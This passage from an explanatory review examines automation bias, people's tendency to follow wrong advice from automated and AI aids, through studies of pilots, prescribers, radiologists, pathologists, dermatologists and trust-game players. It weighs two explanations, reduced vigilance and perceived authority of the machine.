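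The students also had more to gain from correct alerts, because they made so many mistakes without them. Correct alerts prevented about 43 mistakes of these two kinds per 100 patients, and faulty alerts added about 86 per 100. By the same arithmetic, the software could be wrong for about one patient in three before it did more harm than good. This again treats all mistakes as equal, but giving a patient a dangerous drug is usually worse than withholding a safe one, and one of the nine unsafe prescriptions was potentially lethal.

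Lyell and colleagues expected harder cases and interruptions to increase automation bias, but found no significant effect of either. They chose a sample size to detect differences of 25 points or more between faulty alerts and no alerts, so the experiment could have missed a smaller effect of interruptions. The students were also not yet doctors, and most rated their own knowledge of medicines as only fair.

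### Experts reading medical images

Experience does not always protect people from automation bias. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues studied radiologists reading mammograms. According to Jovchevski and colleagues' summary, wrong recommendations significantly reduced accuracy at every level of experience, although the less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow them. In the 1998 study of airline pilots, Mosier and colleagues found that the more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors.

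Some evidence also comes from routine medical care. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary treatment. These figures do not measure how often the same clinicians would have made the mistake without the computer's reading.

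In pathology, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) compared each expert's AI-aided tumour-cell estimates with the same expert's unaided estimates. Twenty-eight experts assessed 20 tissue images alone, and again two weeks later with an AI program's predictions. The program was real, and its mistakes were not staged for the study. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

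One common method of DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. They recorded automation bias when an expert who had been right without the aid gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong prediction. This happened in 38 of the 560 aided estimates (about 7%), more than the 29 that changed from wrong to right.

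By that measure, the program did slightly more harm than good. Yet the experts' estimates were on average closer to the true percentages when they had its help. Both results can be true because the measure counts only whether an estimate crosses the 25% line, not how far it moves. If the true figure is 26%, a shift from 27% to 24% counts as an error, but a shift from 27% to 80% does not.

Some of the 38 changes may also have been unrelated to the program. Experts often disagree about this kind of estimate, and the same expert may well give a different number when seeing an image again two weeks later. No group repeated the task without the aid, so the experiment cannot show how many correct answers would have changed anyway.

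Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far the program pulled the experts towards its own figure. A standard measure for this is the weight of advice. If *I* is a person's initial estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final estimate, it is:

(*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

If an expert first says 20%, sees a prediction of 40% and settles on 30%, they have moved halfway towards the prediction, so the weight on the advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. In a related statistical analysis, the program's prediction influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the expert's own earlier judgement did.

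A high weight does not by itself show a bias, because averaging two independent estimates is often sensible. Rosbach and colleagues cite work suggesting that a weight of about 0.5 is generally rational when the advice is independent and well meant, though people typically give advice a weight of only about 0.3. The experts gave the program too much weight when they gave it equal weight on images it had misread, but they could not easily tell which images those were.

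An overturn rate of 7% falls within the 6% to 11% range that Rosbach and colleagues cite from other medical fields. They also cite a pooled estimate that wrong computer advice makes a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely. This increase is relative, so an error rate of 20% would rise to about 25%.

### Wrong advice from language models

Chatbots can explain their advice at length in fluent prose, which might make a wrong answer harder to reject than a wrong mark on a scan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that tested this in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically.

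Half of the physicians could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. Using the advice was optional. Blinded assessors scored the physicians' reasoning, and the group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, against 73.3% for the group with planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the three altered cases account for the whole gap, the gap on those cases was about 28 points.

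The trial shows convincingly that wrong advice leads to worse diagnoses than right advice. It is less informative about automation bias because it had no group without advice. The protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), measures automation bias as the gap in accuracy between the two groups. But a physician who ignored bad advice and worked alone would also score lower than one who had good advice, without showing any bias. If physicians would have scored 75% alone, the planted errors lowered their accuracy very little, and most of the gap is the benefit of the correct recommendations. If they would have scored 85% alone, nearly all of the gap is harm from the errors.

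The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so it matters little to this result that ChatGPT-4o is now an old model. Its age matters more to how often physicians would encounter such errors in practice. A better model makes fewer mistakes, so people may check it less.

In another randomised study, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically wrong AI recommendations. The recommendations lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations of the AI's output did not remove the effect.

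### Changing a correct answer

A different kind of study asks people to answer alone first, then shows them the AI's answer and lets them change their own. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries each answered 16 questions this way. After answering each question alone, they saw an answer from a system that combines a language model with a library of guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and cites its sources.

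The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In 48 decisions, the physician was initially right and the system was wrong, and the physicians gave up their correct answer in 17 of these (35%). The other six of the 23 abandoned answers must have come when the system was right, so wrong advice cannot have caused them.

Chanda and colleagues argue that this was selective reliance, not automation bias. They would expect automation bias to make physicians give up nearly all of their correct answers when the system disagreed. That test is stricter than most definitions in this research, under which a person who wrongly defers a third of the time can still be biased on those occasions, even if their reliance is sensible overall.

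The physicians abandoned a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a cited source supported the system's wrong answer, compared with 2 of the 25 where they saw no support. The researchers did not assign the supportive citations at random, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. A physician who already doubted her answer might have judged the sources more generously. Still, these physicians had looked at evidence before they changed their minds, so telling them to check the sources would not have helped much if the sources seemed to confirm the mistake.

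People are probably less vulnerable to an aid's influence when they answer before seeing its advice, because they have to think about the case before the advice can replace that thinking. This largely rules out weak automation bias. The prescribing students had no such protection, because an alert appeared as soon as they entered a prescription. A low rate in a study where people answer first is therefore weak evidence of a low rate in a workplace where the recommendation is on the screen from the start.

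The same behaviour can look rare or common depending on the denominator. In the dermatology study, physicians abandoned 17 correct answers after receiving wrong advice. That is 35% of the cases in which a correct physician received wrong advice, but only 2.3% of all 736 decisions. The 35% figure describes how people respond when wrong advice contradicts their correct answer. The 2.3% figure also depends on how often that happens, which makes it more useful to a hospital estimating total harm.

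### Small effects and null results

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial that found very little harm from automation bias. Pathologists worked both with and without an AI model, and the model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 aided observations. Only 12 of these showed a loss of accuracy that met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction.

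That is 0.2% of all the observations, but 10% of the 120 in which the model was wrong. The overall rate was low mostly because the model was rarely wrong. The 10% is still well below the 35% in the dermatology study, but the two figures are not quite comparable because the pathologist might have got some of those 120 cases wrong even without the model.

People sometimes make more errors by ignoring an aid's correct advice than by following its wrong advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI teammates. The human players agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI systems and then gave a final answer. Over 1,440 decisions, they failed to adopt correct suggestions in 3.9% of opportunities and were misled by wrong ones in 1.7%. They missed correct suggestions much more often when one of the AI systems agreed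 with the team's own wrong answer.

The players had reasons to be sceptical. The AI systems' accuracy on the questions ranged from 30% to 80%, and the players could watch them make embarrassing mistakes during the game, which is quicker and plainer feedback than most doctors get about a diagnostic program's errors. One AI teammate gave "Willy Wonka" as its answer with 90% confidence when the correct answer was "Christ", and the team immediately asked to mute it.

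Some medical trials also suggest that physicians can fail to use good advice. *AI Consilium* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that AI improved diagnosis, but physicians working with it were not clearly better than the AI alone. These trials were not designed to isolate responses to wrong advice, but they make it hard to believe that physicians generally accept any advice a chatbot gives.

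Alon-Barkat and Busuioc looked for automation bias in public-sector decisions, including decisions by civil servants, and did not find it. Participants who received advice from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than participants who received equivalent advice from a human expert.

This null result answers a narrower question than the medical experiments. Skitka and Lyell and colleagues compared people with and without an aid, so they could detect any harm from following its mistakes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people give advice more weight because it comes from a machine. An official who defers too readily to both the algorithm and the expert would show no bias in their comparison, but could still approve a harmful recommendation.

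## The salient cue: why people stop looking

People in the flying and prescribing experiments followed wrong cues even though they could have found the right answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, gives two reasons why people accept wrong advice from automated systems. They may overlook signs of an error, or they may consider the system's judgement better than their own. The psychologists who named automation bias favoured the first reason, which they attributed to people's tendency to save effort.

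### From a message to a decision

In Jovchevski and colleagues' reconstruction, the account begins with the idea that people are "cognitive misers", who put as little mental effort into a decision as they can. Reading one line of text takes very little effort compared with reading several gauges, checking each against its normal range and working out what they mean together.

The aid's message is also the easiest thing to notice. It may flash, sound or appear in a part of the screen reserved for it, while a gauge drifting out of range only moves. Skitka worries that aids can be so psychologically "loud" that people miss other relevant information.

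An aid's message also needs less interpretation than a gauge reading. A pilot reading a temperature gauge has to decide whether the temperature is too high and what to do about it, whereas an aid can name both the fault and the remedy. Jovchevski and colleagues cite Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that automation bias tends to be stronger when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only supports the user's analysis. This finding fits the salient-cue account, although a specific instruction may also sound more authoritative.

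Once a person has an answer they can act on, checking another source takes effort and usually confirms what they already believe. People therefore learn from experience to stop early, since doing so leads to errors only on the rare occasions when the aid is wrong.

People may not feel that they are cutting corners when they rely on an aid. Skitka's students reported trying equally hard with and without one. But she asked whether they had tried to track the target better and respond faster, so a student who had stopped checking the gauges could truthfully have given the same answers.

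### When the cue is silence

When an aid gives no alert, people can fail to start looking, much as an alarm can lead them to stop looking too soon. On this account, the students in Skitka's study who had an aid missed events because they were waiting for it to prompt them. The students without an aid had no prompts to wait for, so they kept watching the gauges.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in breast screening. Ten readers from the NHS screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 mammograms while a device tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI program that marked suspicious areas. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the program failed to mark and 14 healthy cases that it marked wrongly.

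The median reader caught 71% of the 14 unmarked cancers (about ten) without the program, but 39% (between five and six) with it. The readers were experienced specialists who had found most of these cancers unaided, so difficult images or lack of skill are unlikely to explain the drop.

In the wrongly marked cases, however, the share of healthy women the readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. Following the marks would have lowered it. The absence of a mark seems to have influenced the readers more than a false mark did.

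Both results could also arise if readers became more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, because they would then miss more cancers and clear more healthy women. The round without AI always came first, so the study can't fully separate the program's influence from a change in the readers' habits between rounds. Even so, a fall from 71% to 39% is a very large change to attribute to a six-week gap.

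### Three scenarios with nothing left to look up

Omission errors fit the effort account well because a person who has noticed a problem would normally respond to it. Commission errors are more ambiguous because a student who obeys a wrong directive may not have looked at the gauges, or may have read them and given them too little weight. Skitka calls the first possibility "short-circuited" analysis and the second discounting. If discounting were the cause, an aid would change how people interpret the other evidence.

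Skitka tested whether people make commission errors because they don't look at the gauges or because they discount them. The test removed the need to search by putting the gauge readings in front of people. If they err because they don't look, this should stop the errors. If they discount the gauges, they should still favour the computer.

In the first of three scenario studies, 70 students imagined being airline pilots who heard a loud bang, smelled smoke and found the aircraft hard to handle. The flight computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting that engine down, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Skitka modelled the dilemma on the 1992 engine-fire study. Before choosing, each student had to show that they understood what each source recommended.

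The students then decided which engine to turn off under 18 sets of conditions. The computer and the gauges were each correct 90%, 80% or 50% of the time. (Some passages of Skitka's report give the highest figure as 99%.) The nearest airport was close or far away, which changed the danger of turning off the wrong engine. Skitka scored each choice +1 if the student followed the computer and −1 if the student followed the gauges, so an average of zero meant no preference.

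A second study put 69 students in a car whose computer and gauges disagreed about whether the engine was overheating. In a third, 61 students supervised a nuclear reactor whose computer and gauges disagreed about whether the coolant flow had failed. The reactor study used only the 90% and 80% reliabilities.

| Scenario | Students | Mean preference (−1 gauges, +1 computer) | Standard deviation | Share of choices that followed the computer (rough 95% range) |
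|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | 70 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 51% (46–55%) |
| Car | 69 | −0.01 | 0.51 | 50% (43–56%) |
| Nuclear reactor | 61 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 52% (44–60%) |

The last column shows Skitka's averages as percentages, with an estimate, based on her standard deviations, of how far chance could have moved them. The airliner study suggests that any general preference for the computer was small at most. The reactor study is less precise and could have missed a modest preference.

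In the airliner scenario, the great majority of students followed whichever source was more reliable, and when the two were equally reliable, they chose each about equally often. Those ties are informative because a student who trusted computers more could have favoured the computer without going against the stated figures. The averages for the ties leaned slightly towards the computer, but by no more than chance could explain.

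Skitka concluded that the students in her flying task made commission errors because they didn't check the gauges, not because they checked and discounted the readings. If so, omission and commission errors have much the same cause, a lapse of vigilance.

#### The students who leaned one way

An average score of zero can come from two groups that lean in opposite directions. In the airliner study, the most common individual scores were −0.33 and +0.33, and Skitka took this to mean that some students systematically preferred the gauges and others the computer.

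The design suggests a more innocent explanation for the two peaks. Of the 18 choices, the computer was more reliable in six, the gauges were more reliable in six, and the two were equal in six. A student who always followed the more reliable source and sided with the computer in every tie would follow the computer 12 times and the gauges six times, for a score of +0.33, while one who sided with the gauges in every tie would score −0.33. The two peaks match these scores, although other patterns of choices could produce them too.

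Skitka also gave the students personality questionnaires, and in each study one trait correlated with following the computer: closed-mindedness in the airliner study, intolerance of ambiguity in the car study and a preference for order in the reactor study. All three belong to a scale that measures the desire for a quick, definite answer, and on the effort account, people with that desire should stop searching early. But the correlations were weak (0.26 or 0.27), each appeared in only one study, and she tested enough traits to expect an occasional correlation by chance.

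The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the human preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of automation bias. The scenarios were poorly suited to detecting such a link because they gave the students no search for information that they could cut short. Skitka herself thought that this had probably hidden any differences between individuals.

### The preference for doing something

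In the airliner scenario, students chose between two actions. In the other two scenarios, one source called for action and the other indicated that nothing was wrong. Skitka varied which source called for action because, in her flying task, the aid's directives had always been to act, while the gauges usually showed no need to. Students might have followed the aid's wrong directives because they preferred acting to waiting, whatever the source.

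For half of the students in the reactor study, the computer called for an emergency shutdown while the gauges were normal. Their average score was 0.36, meaning they followed the computer in about 68% of their choices. For the other half, the gauges showed a coolant failure while the computer reported that all systems were fine. Their average score was −0.38, meaning they followed the gauges in about 69% of their choices. Both groups chose to shut the reactor down a little over two-thirds of the time, whether the warning came from the computer or the gauges.

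The car study showed a similar pattern. When the students imagined themselves in a safe neighbourhood, they tended to stop the car if either source reported a fault, even if it was the less reliable one. This preference disappeared when they imagined an unsafe neighbourhood, where stopping was also dangerous.

Skitka calls this an action bias and regards it as less rational than following the more reliable source. Reliability isn't all that matters, though. Suppose a computer that is right 80% of the time reports a coolant failure, gauges that are right 90% of the time show nothing wrong, and a failure was as likely as not beforehand. By the calculation used earlier for conflicting sources, the chance of a real failure is about 31%. Shutting down is then the better choice if ignoring a real failure would be more than about 2.2 times as bad as a needless shutdown. A release of radioactivity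 would easily meet that condition, while a few hours without electricity for thousands of homes is a much smaller harm. (If coolant failures are very rare to begin with, the harm has to be correspondingly greater.)

Caution may not explain all of the students' preference for shutting down. When Skitka told them that a failure would pose no health hazard, the preference weakened considerably but did not disappear. The students seem to have responded to the stakes as well as to the reliabilities.

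This makes the earlier commission errors harder to interpret. Some of the students who obeyed wrong directives in the flying task may have been ready to act on any warning. Similarly, some students in the prescribing study may have withheld safe medicines after false alarms without having much faith in the software, because heeding a warning about a dangerous drug can feel like the cautious choice.

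Omission errors are harder to explain by a preference for action, which should make people more likely to respond to a red gauge when the aid is silent. Yet the aided students missed far more of these events than the unaided ones. In the reactor study, where the students could not avoid knowing what the gauges showed, they usually acted despite the computer's all-clear. This difference strongly supports the idea that people make omission errors because they haven't noticed the evidence.

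### How much the scenarios prove

The scenarios are weaker evidence about commission errors. Skitka's students didn't discount the gauges on paper, so she inferred by elimination that the students in the flying task had failed to look at theirs. But in the flying task she recorded responses and tracking accuracy, not where anyone looked.

Imagined choices also favour careful reasoning more than real ones do. The students smelled no smoke and had no other task to keep up with. They answered a series of almost identical questions in which little changed except the reliability figures, which encourages people to compare the numbers. They also had none of the habits that a pilot forms over years of flying with a computer that is nearly always right.

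Most importantly, Skitka told participants how reliable each source was. A pilot rarely knows that a gauge is right 80% of the time and has to judge each source by impression. A pilot who greatly overestimates the computer could discount the gauges in the belief that the computer is the better source. The scenarios therefore show that people can weigh a computer fairly when they know how reliable it is, but not that they estimate its reliability fairly themselves.

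This objection is weaker for the flying task, because those students knew their gauges were always accurate. If they had read a normal gauge, they would have had little reason to obey a directive that contradicted it. Failure to check is the more plausible explanation in their case, though it may not apply in a workplace where every source is fallible.

### Looking without taking it in

Skitka's two explanations do not cover a pilot who looks at a gauge without taking in the reading. The scenario studies could not detect this mistake because the students had to state what each source recommended before they chose.

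In Parasuraman and Manzey's attentional account, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, operators who expect the aid to be right give the other displays less attention. They may look at those displays less often or take in less when they look. How much attention they give depends on the person, the situation and the system, which helps explain why the same aid can mislead someone on one day and not on another.

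People can show automation bias even when they have only one task. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, found it in single tasks such as looking for cancer on a scan or interpreting an electrocardiogram. Competing tasks may make the bias worse, but people can also pay too little attention to a single image when it is all they have to look at.

Eye-tracking tests this more directly than counting errors does. In Taib and colleagues' study, readers' eyes came to rest 0.44 times a second when they examined cancers the program had missed, compared with 0.47 without the program. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' view that this reflected "reduced search effort and fewer pauses".

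The average rate of pauses fell by only about 6%, however, while the share of cancers caught fell by almost half. The few missing pauses might have been ones that would have fallen on tumours. But the readers may also have looked at some tumours without recognising them, or noticed something odd and dismissed it because the program had not marked it. An average cannot distinguish between these cases. That would require a record of whether, and for how long, each reader looked at each tumour.

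Hall also reports that the readers' search changed only on cases where the program was wrong. If people search less when the program marks nothing, they should also have searched less on healthy images that it correctly left unmarked, since they could not know when it was wrong. The test set contained only six of those images, which the researchers acknowledged as a limitation, so the effect may have been present but undetectable.

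In other settings, AI doesn't noticeably shorten the search. *Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems*, a preliminary study of experts reading dental X-rays, found that they looked at the software's interface for about 5.5 seconds with AI and 2.3 seconds without it. They also spent slightly longer on the X-ray with AI (54 seconds against 49), though that difference could easily be chance. The experts appear to have looked at the program's output in addition to doing their own inspection. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study of chest X-rays, concluded that readers respond differently to computer prompts depending on the type of imaging.

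### When people have already looked

An experiment described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* casts doubt on how far people go wrong because the aid's message replaces their own search. If that were the reason, those who examine the case first should be much better protected. The researchers altered 30% of an AI program's ratings by one category on a scale of how suspicious a breast finding looks, without telling the radiologists. When the altered rating appeared first, the radiologists followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When it appeared after their own initial reading, they revised a correct impression towards it at nearly the same rate, 33.9%.

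The rates are not strictly comparable. A radiologist who agrees with a wrong rating shown first might have made the same mistake alone, while the second figure concerns correct impressions that the radiologist gave up. A difference of one category is also small enough for a competent radiologist to doubt her own judgement. Still, radiologists who had already formed a view had looked at the image, so a skipped search cannot explain why they changed it. They may have done so out of reasonable respect for a second opinion.

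Participants in the fact-checking study *Show me the evidence* (2026) saw the evidence on the screen beside the AI's answer. They reported using it in roughly 65% to 71% of cases, depending on how the system presented its answer. In every version, they used the evidence more often than the AI's verdict or explanation, as the effort account predicts when checking is easy.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants agreed with the AI's advice more often when they said they had not used the evidence (64% of trials) than when they said they had (50%). When they had not used it, they relied most often on the AI's explanation (59%) and much less often on their own knowledge (27%). Many apparently thought the AI's output was enough to decide on. But participants chose when to consult the evidence, so some of the gap may exist because people who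 already agreed with the AI had less reason to check.

Seeing an AI's answer can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes an experiment with 853 participants in which AI advice appeared automatically in some conditions. The advice sharply reduced how often people declined to answer. Paying people for accuracy made them slightly more willing to decline, but it improved their accuracy only when they had no AI advice.

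This result is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the effort account, because if people accept advice only to save effort, paying them to be right should make them think harder and catch more mistakes. The payments may have been too small to do that, or the participants may have lacked the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer however hard they tried. People may also feel that there is nothing left to work out once they have an answer. In an earlier version of the experiment, where participants had to request the advice, those with money at stake requested it substantially less often. They seem to have been wary of the advice when they could avoid it, but that wariness did not make them more accurate when the advice appeared unasked.

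Whether belief in the superiority of computers or lack of vigilance better explains deference may depend on how easy the contrary evidence is to reach. Jovchevski and colleagues cite earlier work by Skitka's group in which people followed a computer's recommendation even though it directly contradicted information they could easily see. Their belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted whether they complied. In the later flying experiments, where people had to keep watching for the contrary evidence, the same belief was only weakly related to commission errors, and Skitka's group concluded that vigilance and effort mattered far more.

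## Authority: why people follow an aid against the evidence

The other main explanation of automation bias, which Jovchevski and colleagues call the overtrust account, is that people look at the evidence but give the system's recommendation more weight because they think its judgement is better than their own. A pilot could read a gauge correctly, notice that it contradicts the computer and conclude that she must have misunderstood the gauge.

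Parasuraman and Manzey, whose work on attention supports the salient-cue account, also traced automation bias and complacency to "overtrust in the proper function of an automated system" (quoted in Jovchevski and colleagues). The two explanations are compatible, because someone who thinks an aid is nearly always right has a reason to watch the other displays less. Trust may therefore explain both why people stop looking and why they disregard what they find.

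Authority here means being thought to know better. It differs from the authority to give orders, although both can produce the same behaviour. *Overtrust in Algorithms* (Schreck, Klingbeil and Grützner, 2023) compares overtrust with Milgram's obedience experiments, in which people followed an authority figure's orders against their better judgement. A clerk who approves whatever the software recommends because his manager insists on it is obeying the manager rather than deferring to the software, and he may be certain that the software is wrong.

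### Where the authority comes from

People can form expectations of a system before they have seen it work. Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) compared reliance on automated and human aids in three experiments, in which nearly 275 students at Cameron University in Oklahoma had to detect targets by eye. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, most of those asked to predict the aids' performance expected the automated one to do substantially better.

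People's expectations of AI can leave them worse off than they would be alone. In an experiment in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants read game show transcripts and tried to tell truth from lies with the help of AI advisers. When the adviser was poor and they didn't know it, participants detected the truth less well than they did alone. Their performance recovered once they learned how good the adviser was. A good adviser helped them whether or not they knew its quality. The researchers found that participants' expectations of AI contributed to their undue reliance on the poor advisers.

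Participants who did not know the adviser's record relied on those expectations because they had little else to go on. The experiment varied only whether people knew how accurate the adviser was, but many systems also don't show how they reach an answer. A user who can't follow the reasoning can't find the faulty step in it and has to accept or reject the answer as a whole, even if they know the system's accuracy.

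People also judge a system by their own experience of it, sometimes on very little evidence. *Dynamics of reliance on algorithmic advice* reports a study in which participants played rock–paper–scissors with an algorithm's help. They often underused its recommendations, particularly after early errors, but relied on it increasingly if its early predictions succeeded. A few rounds are a poor basis for either reaction. An algorithm that predicts the opponent's move half the time is much better than guessing, which succeeds one time in three, but its first three predictions would all be wrong in one game out of eight.

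A radiologist who has used a program for years has good evidence of how reliable it is, but that evidence comes mostly from ordinary scans. It gives her good reason to trust the program on another ordinary scan, but much less reason to trust it on an unusual one, where she may need to decide whether to overrule it.

Presentation can make a system seem more authoritative without changing the information it has. Mary Cummings, who researches military decision aids, argues in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that a computer system may weaken its users' sense of responsibility, and that the problem is worse when they see the interface as a legitimate authority. She is making an argument about design, not measuring how much a confident tone or an official-looking screen changes what people do.

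### Explaining a machine's mistakes

An aid may lose its authority once people see it make errors. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, a later paper from Dzindolet's group, students looked at slides of terrain and decided whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier. At first they considered their automated aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. That explanation increased both their trust in the aid and their reliance on it.

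Jovchevski and colleagues report that an explanation had this effect even when they told participants that the aid had made twice as many errors as the participants had. If a participant is wrong on 10% of slides and the aid on 20%, the aid is right in only about 31% of their disagreements. She should therefore usually keep her own answer, however good the explanation for the aid's mistakes.

An explanation can still be useful if it shows when to doubt the aid. A student who learns that the aid mistakes tree stumps for soldiers can look for stumps and follow its advice on slides without them. An explanation that only makes the errors seem understandable gives her no way to identify them, but it may raise her trust because she no longer sees the errors as a sign that the aid is generally unreliable.

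The distrust that followed unexplained errors is a problem for the overtrust account, because if seeing a few mistakes is enough to destroy people's trust in an aid, those who work with imperfect aids should soon stop deferring to them. One answer is that they often don't see the mistakes. A pilot who follows a wrong directive without checking the gauges may never learn that it was wrong, and a doctor may not find out for months that a program missed a tumour. People who trust an aid too much to check it would then miss the errors that could reduce their trust.

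### An adviser called an AI

The students at Cameron University still had to search for the soldier, so lack of effort could explain some of their reliance. Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, used a task in which people judged the evidence before receiving any advice. Participants played six rounds of a trust game, in which one player decides whether to risk money on another's cooperation. They kept the same role throughout but played a different stranger each round.

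In the fourth round, the first player studied the new partner's record of past choices and judged how likely the partner was to cooperate. Some players then received advice labelled as coming from an AI, others received advice labelled as coming from an expert, and a control group received none.

Among people who had judged their partner very likely to defect, 6% of the control group cooperated, compared with 44% of those who received AI advice to cooperate. Expert advice had no significant effect. Klingbeil and colleagues conclude that merely knowing that advice came from an AI caused people to rely on it too much, even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment.

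The design, as the team described it earlier, gives several reasons to think these people should have ignored the advice. Schreck and colleagues presented the AI as a generative pre-trained transformer, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, instructed to base its advice on the partner's previous decisions. It therefore had no private information about the partner. Participants received advice only once, so they had no earlier good advice from the AI to justify overruling their own judgment.

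#### What following the advice could cost

The same 2023 design sets out the payoffs. The first player keeps a sum of money or hands it all over, in which case it triples. The second player then either keeps everything or returns half. With a stake of $10, for example, the possible results are:

| First player's choice | Second player's choice | First player ends with | Second player receives |
|---|---|---|---|
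| Keep the $10 | None | $10 | $0 |
| Hand it over | Return half of the $30 | $15 | $15 |
| Hand it over | Keep all $30 | $0 | $30 |

If *p* is the chance that the partner returns half, handing over the money earns a player $15 × *p* on average, while keeping it guarantees $10. A player who cares only about her own earnings should therefore cooperate only if *p* is above two-thirds.

Someone who thinks her partner very likely to defect might put *p* at 10%. For advice to raise that to two-thirds, the adviser would have to be right about 95% of the time:

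(0.1 / 0.9) × *a* / (1 − *a*) > 2, so *a* > 18/19

Here *a* is the adviser's accuracy, assumed to be the same for partners who cooperate and partners who defect. If she puts *p* at 20%, the adviser still has to be right 89% of the time. Both figures are too low, because they treat the advice as independent of her own assessment, and the AI had read the same record. It would be hard to justify that much confidence in a first-time adviser's prediction of what a stranger will do.

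Klingbeil and colleagues report that overreliance frequently led to inefficient outcomes for the person advised and undesired effects on third parties. Both could happen under the game's payoffs. A player who follows bad advice to cooperate loses her $10 stake, while the partner who exploits her gains $30. If she instead follows bad advice not to cooperate with a reliable partner, she misses out on $5, and the partner, who never saw the advice, misses out on $15.

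Decisions about credit and jobs have a similar structure, and Schreck and colleagues designed the game with both in mind. If a bank employee follows a wrong recommendation to reject a sound borrower, the bank loses some interest, but the borrower may lose a business.

#### How far the result goes

This experiment is the best evidence here that authority can produce automation bias even when people have checked the evidence. Participants had examined the record and committed to a judgement before the advice arrived. Generosity could explain why some people cooperated with a likely defector, and 6% of the control group did so, which suggests that a few participants had their own reasons. But an expert's advice would have encouraged generous players just as much.

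The difference between the AI and expert groups is less certain than the difference between the AI group and the group given no advice. One effect can be statistically significant and another not, even when the difference between them could easily be due to chance, so the AI and expert groups need to be compared directly. The figures of 6% and 44% also come only from players who had given the most pessimistic judgement, and even among these players, more than half rejected the AI's advice. They were also playing a game for money, which is very different from being a pilot or doctor responsible for someone's life.

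### Belief in the aid and errors in the flying task

The trust game fits the pattern Skitka's group described in 2000, in which believing that computers are superior only weakly predicts commission errors once people have to work to find the contrary evidence. Players in the trust game had their partner's record in front of them, while students in the flying task had to keep checking the gauges.

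Skitka's own report to NASA casts doubt on the word "weakly", at least for beliefs about a particular aid. After the first flying experiment, students rated how far the monitoring aid had helped them respond more accurately. Among the 39 students analyzed, these ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with commission errors, which accounts for about a third of the variation in errors between students. With so few students, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.34 to 0.76, but even 0.34 is not negligible.

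The finding does not directly contradict the 2000 conclusion, which was about a general belief that computers are superior. A person may think computers are overrated and still be convinced that the one she uses is helping her. If so, questionnaires about computers in general will underestimate how much authority a familiar aid has.

The correlation doesn't show that the belief caused the errors either. Skitka asked the question after the session, and students who had followed the aid more often may have justified doing so by telling themselves it had helped. They also had good grounds for agreeing, since students with the aid scored about five points higher overall than those without it. Students could agree that the aid helped without thinking it had more authority than the gauges, which they knew were accurate.

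However, students could have trusted the gauges completely and still doubted their ability to keep up with them while flying. They would then have trusted the aid over their own monitoring, but not over the gauges. The report supports this possibility, because belief in the aid's help had a correlation of 0.44 with omission errors, and a student who hasn't noticed a red gauge can't have overruled it in the aid's favour. If the belief contributed to omissions, it probably did so by making students less watchful.

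### Deferring when unsure of oneself

People may defer to a system because they lack confidence in their own judgement, and this can be reasonable. Jovchevski and colleagues consider a similar objection to their category of strong automation bias, in which a person attends to contrary evidence but follows the aid anyway. The pathology experiment, their main example, did not control for how confident the experts were in their first estimates. An expert who was unsure of an estimate and had found the program reliable might sensibly have preferred its answer.

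If all such cases are rational, strong automation bias could only mean following a recommendation that one is confident is wrong. A sceptic may doubt that people ever do this, in which case the category would be very rare and perhaps incoherent.

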